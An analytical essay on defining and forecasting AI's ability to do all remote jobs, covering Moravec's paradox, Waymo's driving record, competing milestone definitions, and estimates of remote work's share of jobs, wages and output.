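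He is just as doubtful about reasoning. The programs that impressed Moravec worked in closed settings with fixed rules but failed on real-world problems. Reasoning in law or medicine requires common sense and knowledge of the world, and there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning for machines to learn. He suggests that quick, accurate feedback is what matters. A chess program gets it by playing millions of games and learning who won each one, but nobody can grade millions of legal arguments.

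The table weakens the paradox more as a general law than as a guide to jobs. Employers don't pay people to read scripts that no one can read, and they gave the easiest calculations to machines long ago. A forecaster who wants to know which paid work AI will take over first can reasonably ignore many of the tasks that employers don't pay people to do. But Narayanan is right that nobody has tested the paradox on paid work either.

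Vision is also a weaker counterexample to Moravec's paradox than it seems. Machines could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but could not match people at outlining the cats in a photograph until the 2010s, which is the order Moravec would have expected. He never thought the harder skills would remain impossible for machines, and predicted that computers would be powerful enough for them in less than fifty years. The paradox might therefore help forecasters predict which abilities will come later, but it is little help in predicting how much later.

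Erdil admits that his version rests on less evidence than he would like. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* defends reasoning about brains by comparing it with extrapolating from the limits of current machines, which can fail as badly. In 2013 the researchers Frey and Osborne expected automation to depend on whether programmers could plan explicitly for every contingency. Later developments proved them wrong, and a newer extrapolation also failed, mainly because of generative AI. The safest use of the paradox is as a reason to forecast remote and physical work separately, and it is a poor reason to assume that physical work will be automated decades later.

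### Robots and driverless cars

Robots are well behind Moravec's schedule. He expected that between 2000 and 2010, a first generation of general-purpose robots would clean bathrooms, weed lawns and cook gourmet meals. A second generation, in the following decade, would learn from experience. In January 2026, Narayanan still listed a home robot that folds clothes and loads the dishwasher among the things people wonder if they will ever have.

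Moravec had already noticed that each fashionable new method in robotics produced a few simple demonstrations and then got stuck on real problems. A video of a robot loading one dishwasher is therefore weak evidence. Better evidence would be how often the robot succeeds in kitchens that are new to it, how long it takes and how often a person has to step in.

Driving has much better figures, and they don't fit a simple division between easy office work and hard physical work. Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) reports that the company's driverless taxis were giving more than a million rides a month by the spring of that year, and gave over 14 million during the year. That spring, Operator was still struggling with web pages. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports more than half a million rides a week by November 2026. This was well short of the million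 a week that Waymo had hoped to reach by the end of the year, but it is a lot of physical work for AI to do without a driver in the car.

The cars also appear to be safer than human drivers. Over more than 270 million miles up to June 2026, Waymo counted 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study, covering about 50 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that such totals are hard to interpret because Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so the older miles may be weak evidence about the current version.

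Driving was probably automated early because it needs little dexterity. A driver has to see well and anticipate what others will do, but controls the car only with a steering wheel and pedals, and engineers can record all of these inputs. Even so, progress has been slow. Waymo began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago.

Waymo's trouble on freeways shows what remains difficult. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into a closed construction zone on Route 101, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to overtake highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic, and an officer had to swerve in front of it (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public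 safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every city that had them. It had already done so once that year, after similar incidents in May, and gradually resumed the rides from late July.

These incidents are compatible with the good crash record, because the cars drive nearly all their miles in ordinary traffic, where they do very well. The cars sometimes fail in unusual situations that most human drivers would understand at once. A bookkeeping agent could have the same weakness and post thousands of invoices correctly, then respond absurdly when a supplier changes its name.

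Physical errors can also badly disrupt a business. According to Waymo, the November incidents caused no injuries or collisions, yet the company lost its freeway service everywhere. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, reports that it also recalled 4,488 cars and still had no final fix by 28 November. If those cars are the whole fleet, each gives about 16 rides a day, and Waymo would need thousands more to double its business. A company would need only more computing power to double the number of invoices its agents process.

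### Work on the border

Some jobs are hard to classify as either remote or physical. Reimer objects to calling Waymo's cars autonomous, because remote staff help them when they run into problems. If those staff work entirely through a screen, their job is fully remote, so an AI that could do every fully remote job would have to handle the situations that the car's own AI could not.

**Remotely operated machines.** Someone who flies an inspection drone or steers a forklift from a desk in another city has a remote job under the definition of remote work used here, even though the job's whole purpose is to move something physical. Such jobs bring Moravec's paradox back into the milestone, but in a milder form, because the AI has to match only what a person can do with camera pictures, a set of controls, and little or no sense of touch.

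A larger difficulty is that the category of remote jobs can grow. If manufacturers make robots that people can operate from home, cleaning and warehouse jobs could become remote, and the milestone would become harder to reach even though its wording hadn't changed. The 2023 dialogue between Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil avoided this by counting only jobs that were fully remote at the time.

In telehealth, talking to a patient by video is remote work, but pressing on the patient's abdomen is not. Care by video may be worse than care in person, so the milestone must specify which one an AI is compared with. An AI that matched doctors on video calls would meet the milestone for that job, although a patient might still do better to see a doctor in person. It would be unfair to fail the AI for being unable to do a physical examination, since a doctor on a video call can't do one either.

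Some remote work consists of directing a person on site. The kitchen-equipment company's clerk can phone the warehouse and ask someone to count the fryers, but only the call is remote work. An AI could go much further and guide a person with a phone camera through a boiler repair, choosing each step for them to carry out. If the customer would otherwise have called a heating engineer, the AI has taken over the diagnosis, but a person, perhaps one with some training, still has to do the repair.

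In cases like this, a useful test is whether a person could do the whole job from a desk without the employer having to find someone new for the physical part. The clerk passes because the warehouse already has staff who can count, but the heating engineer fails because someone else would have to go to the house.

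## Writing a definition that can be judged

Two people can agree on which jobs are remote, look at the same AI system and still disagree about whether it has reached the milestone. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter that Cotra edits, describes one such dispute from the start of 2026. The writer Dean Ball had claimed that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition, and Cotra and others disagreed. The definition could not settle the dispute because "most economically valuable work" doesn't specify how to measure the value of work, and "outperform" doesn't specify by how much or at what cost.

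*Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* defines AGI as a system able to perform 95% of the remote labour that existed in 2022. It adds that definitions hardly matter, because once AI automates AI research it will soon meet nearly all of them. One reader replied that AI might learn to do remote programming jobs well before it could automate research.

Cotra takes the opposite view in Planned Obsolescence, writing that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. A definition that takes two years longer to meet barely changes a forty-year forecast but doubles a two-year one.

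### Tasks or jobs

Allwork.Space's *AI experts predict 50% chance that AI will automate all human jobs* (2024) describes a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, who gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every possible task by 2047, but an even chance of automating every occupation only by 2116. Machines that outperformed people at every task should also be able to do every occupation, so much of the 69-year gap probably comes from how people react to the words "task" and "occupation".

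Tasks are easier to test than whole jobs, but an AI that succeeds at the tasks may still fail at the job. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic work tasks, while AI's economic effects remained modest.

Jobs and tasks are easy to confuse. In *AI Timelines*, Habryka asked Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil when AI would be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. In the discussion afterwards, Kokotajlo said they had forecast when AI could do 99% of remote *tasks*. An AI that could do 99% of every remote worker's tasks, but never the last 1%, would meet his definition but might fail the original, because it might not be able to replace any of those workers entirely.

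### How much of the work

The published thresholds range from 10% to 99%. In the comments on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, one participant took "drop-in remote worker" to mean AI that could do over "50/90/99%" of remote jobs, without choosing one of the three figures. Another thought a coding agent might qualify.

Economic disruption would already be severe at a 50% threshold, and a few strange occupations can't affect the result. A 99% threshold is much closer to the ordinary meaning of "any job", but whether AI meets it depends on rare, hard jobs. The jobs AI would have to learn to do to go from 90% to 99% are likely to be the ones that require years of experience, unusual judgement or long projects with little feedback.

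A critic of Kokotajlo's forecast argued that software projects that take a skilled person a week might make up less than 1% of remote work, but jobs demanding at least that much ability surely make up more than 1%. An AI that couldn't do those projects would therefore miss the 99% threshold, however well it did everything else.

The percentage also depends on what is counted:

- **People.** Counting the people in each job is simple and treats every worker alike.
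- **Hours.** This handles part-time work better, and it also suits definitions that refer to "labour".
- **Wages.** Weighting by pay comes closer to economic importance, but one surgeon-turned-consultant can then count for as much as six clerks.
- **Occupations.** Counting job titles gives a rare specialism the same weight as bookkeeping, so it makes high thresholds much harder to reach.

Some definitions set a limit on pay instead. Manifold's *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* requires AI to match professionals in 95% of the remote jobs of 2024, but only those who earn no more than the median for their job. If the best-paid programmers do the hardest programming, an AI could pass without being able to replace any of them.

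The definition also needs to specify which work counts in a way that outsiders can check. When Scott Alexander based his definition on "knowledge work", a reader on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, asked whether plumbing counted, since plumbers need a great deal of knowledge. Epoch AI avoids this problem by limiting the question to remote work, which excludes plumbing because it has to be done in person.

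### A fixed reference year

Jobs change in response to AI, which can make the milestone harder to reach as AI improves. A participant in an online discussion of AGI definitions gave the example of freelance jobs on Upwork. An AI agent from late 2025 could have done many of the jobs posted there in 2022. But by 2025 most clients tried ChatGPT before paying anyone, so the jobs still posted were the ones it had failed to do.

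Suppose 1,000 people have remote jobs and AI learns to do 400 of them. Employers cut those 400 jobs, leaving 600 that AI can't do. AI can now do 0% of the jobs that still exist but 40% of the original jobs, and the second figure describes what has happened much better.

Fixing the year in the definition keeps the target from changing. The 2023 dialogue did this with the word "current". A fixed definition also makes forecasts easier to follow over time. *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* has moved its median date back by two years and then forward again, and readers know that the target did not change.

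A list of jobs from 2022 becomes outdated. AI could master those jobs while people earn a living from remote jobs that didn't exist then, which is a reason to publish a second figure for current jobs alongside the original. Testers may also struggle to reconstruct work that nobody does any more, but they can reduce this problem by saving job descriptions, input files and finished work now.

### Able to do the work, or already doing it

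In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander distinguishes AI's ability from its adoption. He defines AGI as AI "intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs", and the "diffusion gap" as the time from that point until AI actually does half of those jobs. The gap includes the time needed to release the AI, satisfy regulators and train it for particular uses, and he thinks it could easily last several years.

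A definition that requires adoption can be judged without imagining what AI could do. But it also counts habit, law and a shortage of chips as limits on the AI's ability. One participant in the discussion of the 2023 dialogue gave the example of conveyancing, the legal work of transferring ownership of a house. He thought existing AI could check the identities and read the documents, and asked whether any solicitors had replaced all their staff with it.

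Planned Obsolescence offers another measure of ability, which is how far output would fall if the people left. Cotra defines "adequacy" as the first point at which AI could produce anything at all by itself. At "parity", removing the AI would hurt output more than removing the people, and at "supremacy", removing the people would increase output. She counted AI research as fully automated if the leading company could fire its technical staff and its rate of progress would fall by less than 25%.

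This test allows for people and machines depending on each other. Farmers would lose most of their harvest without tractors, but tractors haven't reached even adequacy, because they produce nothing without farmers. The test is hard to run, since no company will dismiss its accounts department to try it. Cotra expects adequacy in AI research to pass unnoticed, because nobody would hand the work over to AI that could barely do it.

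### Cost, speed and quality

An AI that needed $1 million of computing a year to replace one accounts clerk would meet a definition with no cost limit. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) sets the strictest limit among the definitions compared here, requiring AI to be better than people in quality, speed and cost.

A question on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on forecasts, uses Aschenbrenner's drop-in remote worker as its standard for AGI but allows some trade-off between speed and cost. An AI that is slower than a person but much cheaper might count if it would commonly make sense to use it instead of hiring someone, but one that is both slower and more expensive doesn't. The question's creator also suggested asking whether bosses hiring for remote positions generally prefer AI.

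Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows far higher costs. Its threshold for automated AI research would be met, for example, if models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at "competitive costs (i.e., within a factor of 5)". That is reasonable in a safety policy, since automated research could become dangerously fast even if it cost more than human research. But an employer choosing between an agent and a clerk would probably not pay five times as much for the agent.

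A participant in the Manifold question posted criteria drafted by the AI model Claude 3.7, including a quality standard of at least a 90% success rate. A single rate doesn't suit every job. An animator whose clients accept nine drafts in ten may be doing well, but a clerk who gets one payment in ten wrong would soon be fired. Comparing the AI with people in the same job avoids the need to choose a rate.

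### Help with set-up and supervision

One writer in an online discussion of AGI definitions proposed treating the AI like a human contractor. After a lot of help with set-up, the AI must do the job with about as much oversight and context as a contractor would get. It must also be able to replace a large share of remote workers. The writer had previously set that share at 50%, but thought even 10% would change a lot.

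In February 2026, Anthropic had to judge Claude Opus 4.6 against a standard of this kind. Its test for one safety threshold was whether the model could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". The model had passed most of the thresholds on short tasks, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of them thought the model could do the job with current or near-future scaffolding, though some thought it could with sufficiently powerful scaffolding and tools. In one automated test, an experimental scaffold had more than doubled the model's performance, so the amount of help allowed could have changed the answer.

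METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found serious problems with the survey. The crucial question allowed three months and modest improvements to scaffolding and tools, and its lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 45% and one who thought it was 1% would have had to give the same answer.

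Five of the 16 initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and said that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question as Anthropic meant it. METR still agreed that the model posed very little risk of this kind, but largely because of other evidence, including its own tests. A definition can easily fail in use, since even people who worked at the company and knew the job in question had read the same threshold differently.

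### The wordings compared

All of these wordings ask what AI can do, and none requires employers to have adopted it.

| Wording | How much work | Reference year | Cost or speed limit | Help allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 dialogue, Habryka | 99% of fully remote jobs | 2023 | None | Unspecified |
| *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* | 95% of remote labour | 2022 | None | Unspecified |
| Scott Alexander, Astral Codex Ten | 90% of knowledge-work jobs | None | None | Unspecified |
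| FutureSearch | Most purely cognitive labour | None | Better than people on both | Unspecified |
| Human-contractor wording | 50% of remote workers, perhaps 10% | None | None | Much set-up, then a contractor's oversight |
| Drop-in worker question, Manifold | Undecided | None | Must commonly make sense instead of hiring | Undecided |

### One system under four wordings

In a hypothetical economy, 1,000 people have fully remote jobs with the same hours, and they are the only knowledge workers. An agent called Deskhand is faster than people at everything. A person in any of these jobs needs two hours of supervision a week, and the yearly costs below include that supervision at $80 an hour for 50 weeks.

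| Work | Jobs | Average pay | Work accepted, Deskhand / person | Deskhand's weekly supervision | Yearly cost, Deskhand / person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts and customer support | 450 | $40,000 | 97% / 95% | 2 hours | $18,000 / $48,000 |
| Animation and video editing | 150 | $60,000 | 93% / 91% | 2 hours | $78,000 / $68,000 |
| Programming and data analysis | 320 | $100,000 | 94% / 92% | 15 hours | $115,000 / $108,000 |
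| Tax and legal advice | 65 | $140,000 | 80% / 93% | 20 hours | $120,000 / $148,000 |
| Rare specialisms, such as insuring satellites | 15 | $260,000 | 45% / 94% | 30 hours | $180,000 / $268,000 |

Deskhand fails the definition that requires **99% of current fully remote jobs**. It does good enough work in the first three rows, which contain 920 jobs, or 92%. If its next version also did good enough work in tax and legal advice, it would reach 98.5% and still fail unless it could also do at least five of the 15 specialist jobs.

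Deskhand passes the threshold of **90% of knowledge-work jobs** with the same 92%, because Alexander's wording doesn't limit cost or supervision. But those 920 people earn $59 million of the economy's $72 million in wages, or 82%, so Deskhand would fail if the definition counted wages instead of jobs.

Deskhand fails the test of doing **most cognitive labour with better quality, speed and cost**. It meets all three conditions only in accounts and customer support, which make up 45% of the work. If cheaper computing cut the cost of animation by a little over $10,000 a year, the share would rise to 60% and Deskhand would pass with no change in its abilities.

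**Deskhand passes at the 50% threshold if it is allowed only as much oversight as a contractor.** In the first two rows, which contain 60% of the jobs, it needs no more supervision than a person would. Programming doesn't count because it requires 15 hours of supervision a week, far more than a contractor would normally get.

### A model definition

The following definition makes each of these choices explicitly:

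> AI reaches the milestone when it can do at least 95% of the fully remote jobs that people held in 2022, weighted by the number of people in each. In each job, it must carry out all the duties for six months, at least as well as a typical person paid to do them and as fast as the job requires. Set-up may take up to three months. After that, the AI must need no more supervision than a new employee, and its total cost, including set-up and supervision, must be no higher than the employee's. Employers need not have adopted it.

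In 2022, chatbots had not yet had much effect on which jobs employers offered. The 95% threshold is a compromise between the ordinary meaning of "any job" and what testers could realistically check. Deskhand, at 45%, would fall well short of it.

Testers could check whether an AI meets a 95% threshold by drawing people at random from a record of the 2022 remote workforce and trying the AI in each person's job. If it succeeded in all of the first 59 jobs, they would have 95% confidence that it could do at least 95% of all the jobs. A 99% threshold would require 299 jobs without a failure at the same confidence. An AI that could do 97% of the jobs would still fail the 59-job test about five times in six, so testers would want a larger sample that allowed some failures.

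The judges should not work for the AI's developer, and where possible they should not know whether a person or the AI did the work. They would also need records of the set-up, every human intervention and the full cost. Disproving a claim to have reached the milestone could take much less work. It would be enough to find one kind of job that employed more than 5% of remote workers in 2022 and that the AI could not do on these terms.

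## Counting the jobs and wages that fall inside it

Testing an AI against 95% of the fully remote jobs of 2022 requires a list of those jobs, and nobody keeps one. Researchers have estimated how many jobs it would include, mostly using the O*NET database. O*NET covers nearly 1,000 occupations, with survey answers about the work, such as how often people send email or wear protective equipment, and lists of tasks, such as the 28 for an accounts clerk. Estimates based on the survey answers differ greatly from those based on the task lists.

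### Ruling occupations out

The best-known estimate of how many people could work from home dates from the first months of the pandemic. In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, Dingel and Neiman (2020) drew up fifteen conditions from the O*NET surveys and classified an occupation as impossible to do from home if it met any one of them.

Seven of the conditions describe the setting. For example, an occupation fails if most respondents work outdoors every day, or if the average respondent spends most of the time walking or running, or uses email less than once a month. The other eight describe activities. An occupation fails if operating vehicles, handling objects or working directly with the public is very important to it.

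Dingel and Neiman then added up the workers in the remaining occupations, using employment and pay data from 2018. These workers held 37% of US jobs and, if people in every occupation work the same hours, earned 46% of wages. On these figures, jobs that people can do from home pay about 45% more, on average, than other jobs.

Dingel and Neiman call the 37% an upper bound, because their conditions leave out many things that would make working from home difficult but not impossible. They also leave out some duties that do make it impossible. None of the conditions concerns cash, so an office occupation can count as doable from home even if many people in it have to go to the bank every Friday.

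As a check, the two economists also judged the occupations by hand. They agreed with each other about 85% of the time and put slightly fewer occupations in the home-working group than the surveys did. The surveys had excluded travel agents and telephone operators, who both economists thought could work from home, and included couriers, mail clerks and ticket takers, who both thought could not.

Some of these errors probably come from the condition about working with the public, since people can serve the public by phone or video. That condition is the only reason for excluding occupations that hold almost 9% of US jobs, so dropping it would raise the estimate from 37% to about 46%.

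Excluding teachers, by contrast, lowers the estimate by about six points, to 31%. Dingel and Neiman counted 98% of America's 8.8 million teachers as able to work from home, which seemed sensible in April 2020, when many schools were teaching online. Teachers therefore make up about a sixth of the jobs in the count, and an AI that could do every other job but could not teach would fail a 95% threshold. Most teachers work in a classroom, and teaching online is very different, so it is better to leave them out.

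A more basic problem with using this estimate for the milestone is that Dingel and Neiman asked whether people can do a job at home, not whether they can do it through a computer. Their method classified all childcare workers as able to work at home, for instance. Childminders can do that, but they have to be physically with the children.

### Counting tasks instead

Matthew Barnett used O*NET's task lists for Epoch AI's study of remote work. He had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label each task as remote or in-person based on its description, then checked a small random sample himself. About 34% of the tasks were remote. But the five most important tasks were all remote in only about 13% of occupations, and the top three were all remote in only 18%.

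Remote tasks are clearly concentrated in certain occupations. In 13% of occupations, the five most important tasks are all remote, compared with the fewer than 1% expected if remote tasks were scattered at random. But many remote tasks belong to jobs that also require in-person work. Remote tasks make up 34% of all tasks, and if every occupation's task list were equally long, the 13% of occupations could account for only about 13 of those 34 percentage points. The other 21 would come from occupations with at least one important in-person task.

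Barnett was surprised by how much his results differed from Dingel and Neiman's. He suggests that the two studies had different purposes. Dingel and Neiman were counting jobs that could continue during the pandemic, when people accepted remote versions of services they would normally have wanted in person. Barnett wanted to know which tasks an AI with control of a computer might soon do.

Differences in method would also produce a gap even if both studies had the same purpose. Dingel and Neiman accept an occupation unless something rules it out, while Barnett's top-five test requires all five tasks to qualify. Dingel and Neiman's 37% is a share of jobs, so an occupation with two million workers counts a thousand times as much as one with two thousand. Barnett's 13% is a share of occupations, so the two count equally. If large office occupations tend to be remote, weighting his figure by the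 number of workers would raise it.

Barnett reports that the labels he checked seemed accurate, but he gives no error rate. Small errors matter a great deal because all five of an occupation's labels have to be right. If GPT-4o wrongly labeled one remote task in twenty as in-person, an occupation with five remote tasks would have only a 77% chance of passing. Labeling in-person tasks as remote would let through occupations that should fail. Barnett's count also gives every task equal weight, however little time it takes.

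A reasonable upper estimate of the share of US jobs that are fully remote is 31%, and a rough lower estimate is 13%. The lower figure is less reliable because it is a share of occupations, and nobody has converted it to a share of workers.

### Where people work now

Far fewer people work from home than could do so under these estimates. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 22.4% of Americans at work in 2025 did at least some of their work at home, and 10.5%, or 16.6 million people, did all of it there. By comparison, 37% of the same workforce would be 58 million people.

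Other surveys give different figures because they measure different things. Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *SWAA September 2026 Updates*, count days, and find that Americans worked about 26% of their full paid days at home in July 2026. Over the previous year, 12% of full-time employees were fully remote, 26% split their time between home and the workplace, and 62% were always on site. They warn that their online survey may over-represent people who are comfortable with technology. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) finds that 35% of people did some or all of their work at home on the days they worked in 2025. This higher figure includes people who spent the day in the office and answered email at home in the evening.

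None of these figures includes work that people do in an office but could do remotely. The pandemic showed how common such work was. In 2018, according to Dingel and Neiman, less than a quarter of full-time workers did any work at home on an average day. In one survey they cite, 35% of respondents were working entirely from home in May 2020. Their jobs can't have changed that much in two years, so they were mostly doing their office work at home, though they probably did some of it less well.

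Many people still work in the office because their employers prefer it. Barrero and colleagues find that employers offer fewer fully remote jobs than their employees want. If a company orders its accounts department back to the office, the number of people working from home falls, but the work is no harder for an AI to do.

Asking people whether they *could* work at home gets closer to the right question. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 29% of wage and salary workers could in 2017–18 (*29 percent of wage and salary workers could work at home*, 2019) and 36.9% could in 2024–25 (*36.9 percent of wage and salary workers could work at home*). The later figure almost exactly matches Dingel and Neiman's 37%, but this may be partly luck, because someone who can work at home only two days a week might well say yes even though their job is not fully remote.

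The gap between how much work could be done remotely and how much actually is varies widely between occupations. The first column of figures below is Dingel and Neiman's estimate, and the other two are the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures for 2025.

| Occupation group | Jobs that people can do from home | People who did some or all work at home | People who did all work at home |
|---|---|---|---|
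| Computer and mathematical | 100% | 65.4% | 36.1% |
| Education, training and library | 98% | 15.0% | 4.2% |
| Legal | 97% | 52.7% | 19.5% |
| Business and financial operations | 88% | 55.9% | 27.9% |
| Management | 87% | 37.9% | 16.5% |
| Office and administrative support | 65% | 25.1% | 14.0% |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 5% | 13.1% | 5.0% |
| Food preparation and serving | 0% | 1.5% | 0.4% |

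Education has the largest gap, which is another reason to doubt that teachers belong in the count. Even among computer and mathematical workers, all of whom could work from home by Dingel and Neiman's estimate, only 36% do so all the time. Most of the others presumably do the same kind of work in an office.

Healthcare shows the opposite pattern, with more people working at home than the first column seems to allow. Dingel and Neiman count only jobs that people can do entirely from home, while the second column includes people who do remote tasks within jobs that are not remote, such as a doctor who writes up notes at home.

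### Poorer countries

Dingel and Neiman also applied their classification to 85 other countries. In Sweden and the United Kingdom, people could do more than 40% of jobs from home, but in Mexico and Turkey they could do fewer than 25%. In countries with less than a third of US income per person, the share of jobs that people could do from home may be only half the US share.

Even that may be too high for the poorest countries, because the method assumes that people in an occupation do the same work everywhere. A bookkeeper who writes in a paper ledger has the same job title as one who uses accounting software, but only the second is doing remote work. The economist Fernando Saltiel avoided this problem by using surveys of workers in ten developing economies, and found shares between 5% and 23%. His figures were about 5% for Ghana and 9% for Laos, where Dingel and Neiman had estimated 14% and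 21%.

### The wage bill

The wages paid for remote work give a rough idea of how much it matters to the economy. Erdil worked out a figure in April 2025, which he then used as a threshold for forecasting. His calculation has four steps:

1. About 60% of US output goes to labour. His figures imply output of about $27 trillion a year, so labour receives about $16 trillion.
2. Jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, by Dingel and Neiman's estimate. That comes to about **$7.4 trillion** a year.
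3. The US produces about a quarter of the world's output. Multiplying by four gives about $30 trillion.
4. Most other countries have fewer remote jobs, so he reduces the total to about **$20 trillion**.

The last step is a judgement, but the evidence from other countries allows a rough check. If the rest of the world had the same share of remote work as the US, it would add about $22 trillion to America's $7.4 trillion. If instead the richer countries producing half of the output outside the US had the US share, and the poorer countries producing the rest had half that share, the world total would be $24 trillion. If the poorer countries had only a quarter of the US share, which is closer to Saltiel's lower figures, the total would be $21 trillion. Erdil's $20 trillion is therefore reasonable, perhaps slightly low.

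The US figure needs updating because US output has since passed $30 trillion a year. At that level, the first two steps give $8.3 trillion, and each further trillion of output adds about $0.28 trillion. The 46% is older than the rest of the calculation because it reflects jobs and pay in 2018.

Replacing the 46% with Barnett's 34% of tasks reduces the updated figure to $6.1 trillion, assuming remote tasks pay no better than other tasks. But Dingel and Neiman's remote jobs account for 37% of workers and 46% of wages. If remote tasks pay the same premium, 34% of tasks would make up about 42% of pay, or $7.6 trillion, which would remove most of the difference between the two methods.

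The choice of starting figure matters more. *The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) puts the US labour market at $9.4 trillion for 151 million workers, little more than half of the $16 trillion in Erdil's first step. The two figures probably measure different things. Labour's share of output usually includes employers' contributions to pensions and health insurance and some of what self-employed people earn, while *The Iceberg Index* adds up wages.

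The table shows how much the answer moves. The world figures use the same ratio between the world and the US as Erdil's.

| Starting figure for US labour | US, 46% remote | US, 34% remote | World, 46% remote | World, 34% remote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, $16 trillion | $7.4 trillion | $5.5 trillion | $20 trillion | $15 trillion |
| Updated output, $18 trillion | $8.3 trillion | $6.1 trillion | $22 trillion | $17 trillion |
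| Chopra and colleagues, $9.4 trillion | $4.3 trillion | $3.2 trillion | $12 trillion | $9 trillion |

The first two rows are better for comparing AI with employees, because an employer who replaces a clerk saves the pension contribution as well as the salary. The third row is closer to what remote workers are paid. All the figures are too high for fully remote jobs alone. The 46% includes teachers, and the 34% includes remote tasks from jobs that also require in-person work.

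The wage bill doesn't measure how much AI companies would earn or how much the economy would grow. If an AI did a clerk's job for a tenth of the clerk's salary, its developer would receive at most that tenth.

### Exposure to AI

The wage bill measures how much remote work there is to automate, regardless of what AI can do. Exposure indices estimate how much of people's work existing AI could technically do. The Iceberg Index, which Chopra and colleagues at MIT, Oak Ridge National Laboratory and other institutions published in October 2025, expresses this estimate in wages.

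"The Iceberg Index" matched more than 13,000 AI tools with more than 32,000 skills in 923 occupations. It counted a skill as automatable if a language model could use an existing tool for the relevant tasks, then weighted skills by importance and wages. By this measure, AI could technically perform skills worth 11.7% of US wages, or about $1.2 trillion a year, many of them in administrative, financial and professional work. Computing and technology occupations accounted for 2.2%, or $211 billion.

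Dividing 11.7% by the 46% of wages in jobs that people can do from home does not show that AI was a quarter of the way to the milestone. One reason is that nurses and others whose jobs are not remote do some of the exposed work, such as paperwork.

The larger problem is that exposure doesn't show whether AI can do any whole job. In a group of 100 accounts clerks on the same salary, exposure is 25% if AI can do a quarter of each clerk's work, but AI can't replace any of them. Exposure is also 25% if AI can do everything that 25 of the clerks do and nothing that the others do, but in that case it can replace 25 people.

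The index doesn't measure quality either. A tool that matches invoices to purchase orders could count towards the clerks' exposure even if it made too many mistakes for an employer to rely on. Chopra and colleagues also assume that a skill AI has shown in one occupation carries over to others, and they acknowledge that this gives an upper bound. But they count only tools that businesses already use, which leaves out what the strongest models could do without such a product. It is hard to say which error is larger, and the tools have improved since 2025.

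A test of the index against real use of AI sorted US states into three groups, once by exposure and once by how much people there used Anthropic's Claude. The two sortings put 69% of states in the same group, compared with about a third expected by chance. But the test used only the 2.2% figure for technology occupations, so it provides little support for the 11.7% figure, most of which comes from other kinds of work.

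Chopra and colleagues compare the index to a map of earthquake zones. They do not present it as a forecast of job losses or of how quickly employers will adopt AI. Someone testing AI on remote jobs could use the index like such a map to choose which occupations to try first.

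## Estimating what its automation would do to output

Remote work's share of wages is a poor guide to how much the economy would grow if AI did all of it. In many pre-industrial societies, farming made up most of the economy. Machines then made farms far more productive, but people wanted only a limited amount of extra food, and farming is now just 1–2% of US output. British textiles, by contrast, became a larger part of the economy during the Industrial Revolution, as powered looms and spinning machines made cloth much easier to produce. Matthew Barnett draws this contrast in his study for Epoch AI and asks which of the two industries remote work would resemble.

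The effect on output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. If the kitchen-equipment company gets a hundred AI clerks, it still can't deliver more fryers than its warehouse staff can load, which suggests a low elasticity. But the AI might also plan routes so that two vans can do the work of three, or diagnose faults by video so that an engineer makes fewer visits. The more such substitutes companies find, the higher the elasticity.

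If the elasticity of substitution between remote work and other work is below 1, the scarcer kind of work holds back output, and the abundant kind earns a shrinking share of income, as farming did. If the elasticity is above 1, the abundant kind's share grows.

### The production function

Barnett uses a standard formula that relates the economy's output to the amounts of remote and in-person work:

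> Y = A[aR^r + (1 − a)N^r]^(1/r)

- **Y** is output.
- **R** is the amount of remote work, whether people or AI do it.
- **N** is the amount of in-person work.
- **A** is overall productivity, which multiplies everything else.
- **a** is the weight of remote work, between 0 and 1.
- **r** sets how easily one kind of work replaces the other. The elasticity is s = 1/(1 − r), so r = −1 gives s = 0.5 and r = 0.75 gives s = 4.

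When s is exactly 1, r is 0 and the formula becomes Y = A × R^a × N^(1 − a).

For a worked example, set A, R and N to 1 today, which makes Y equal to 1 as well. Let a be 0.34, Barnett's estimate of the remote share of tasks, and suppose AI multiplies remote work by 100. Of every 100 workers, 34 did remote work and lose it to AI. If half of them take in-person jobs, 17 people join the 66 who already had such jobs, and N rises to 1.26. At s = 0.5, output is then:

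> Y = 1/(0.34/100 + 0.66/1.26) = 1/(0.0034 + 0.5238) = 1.9

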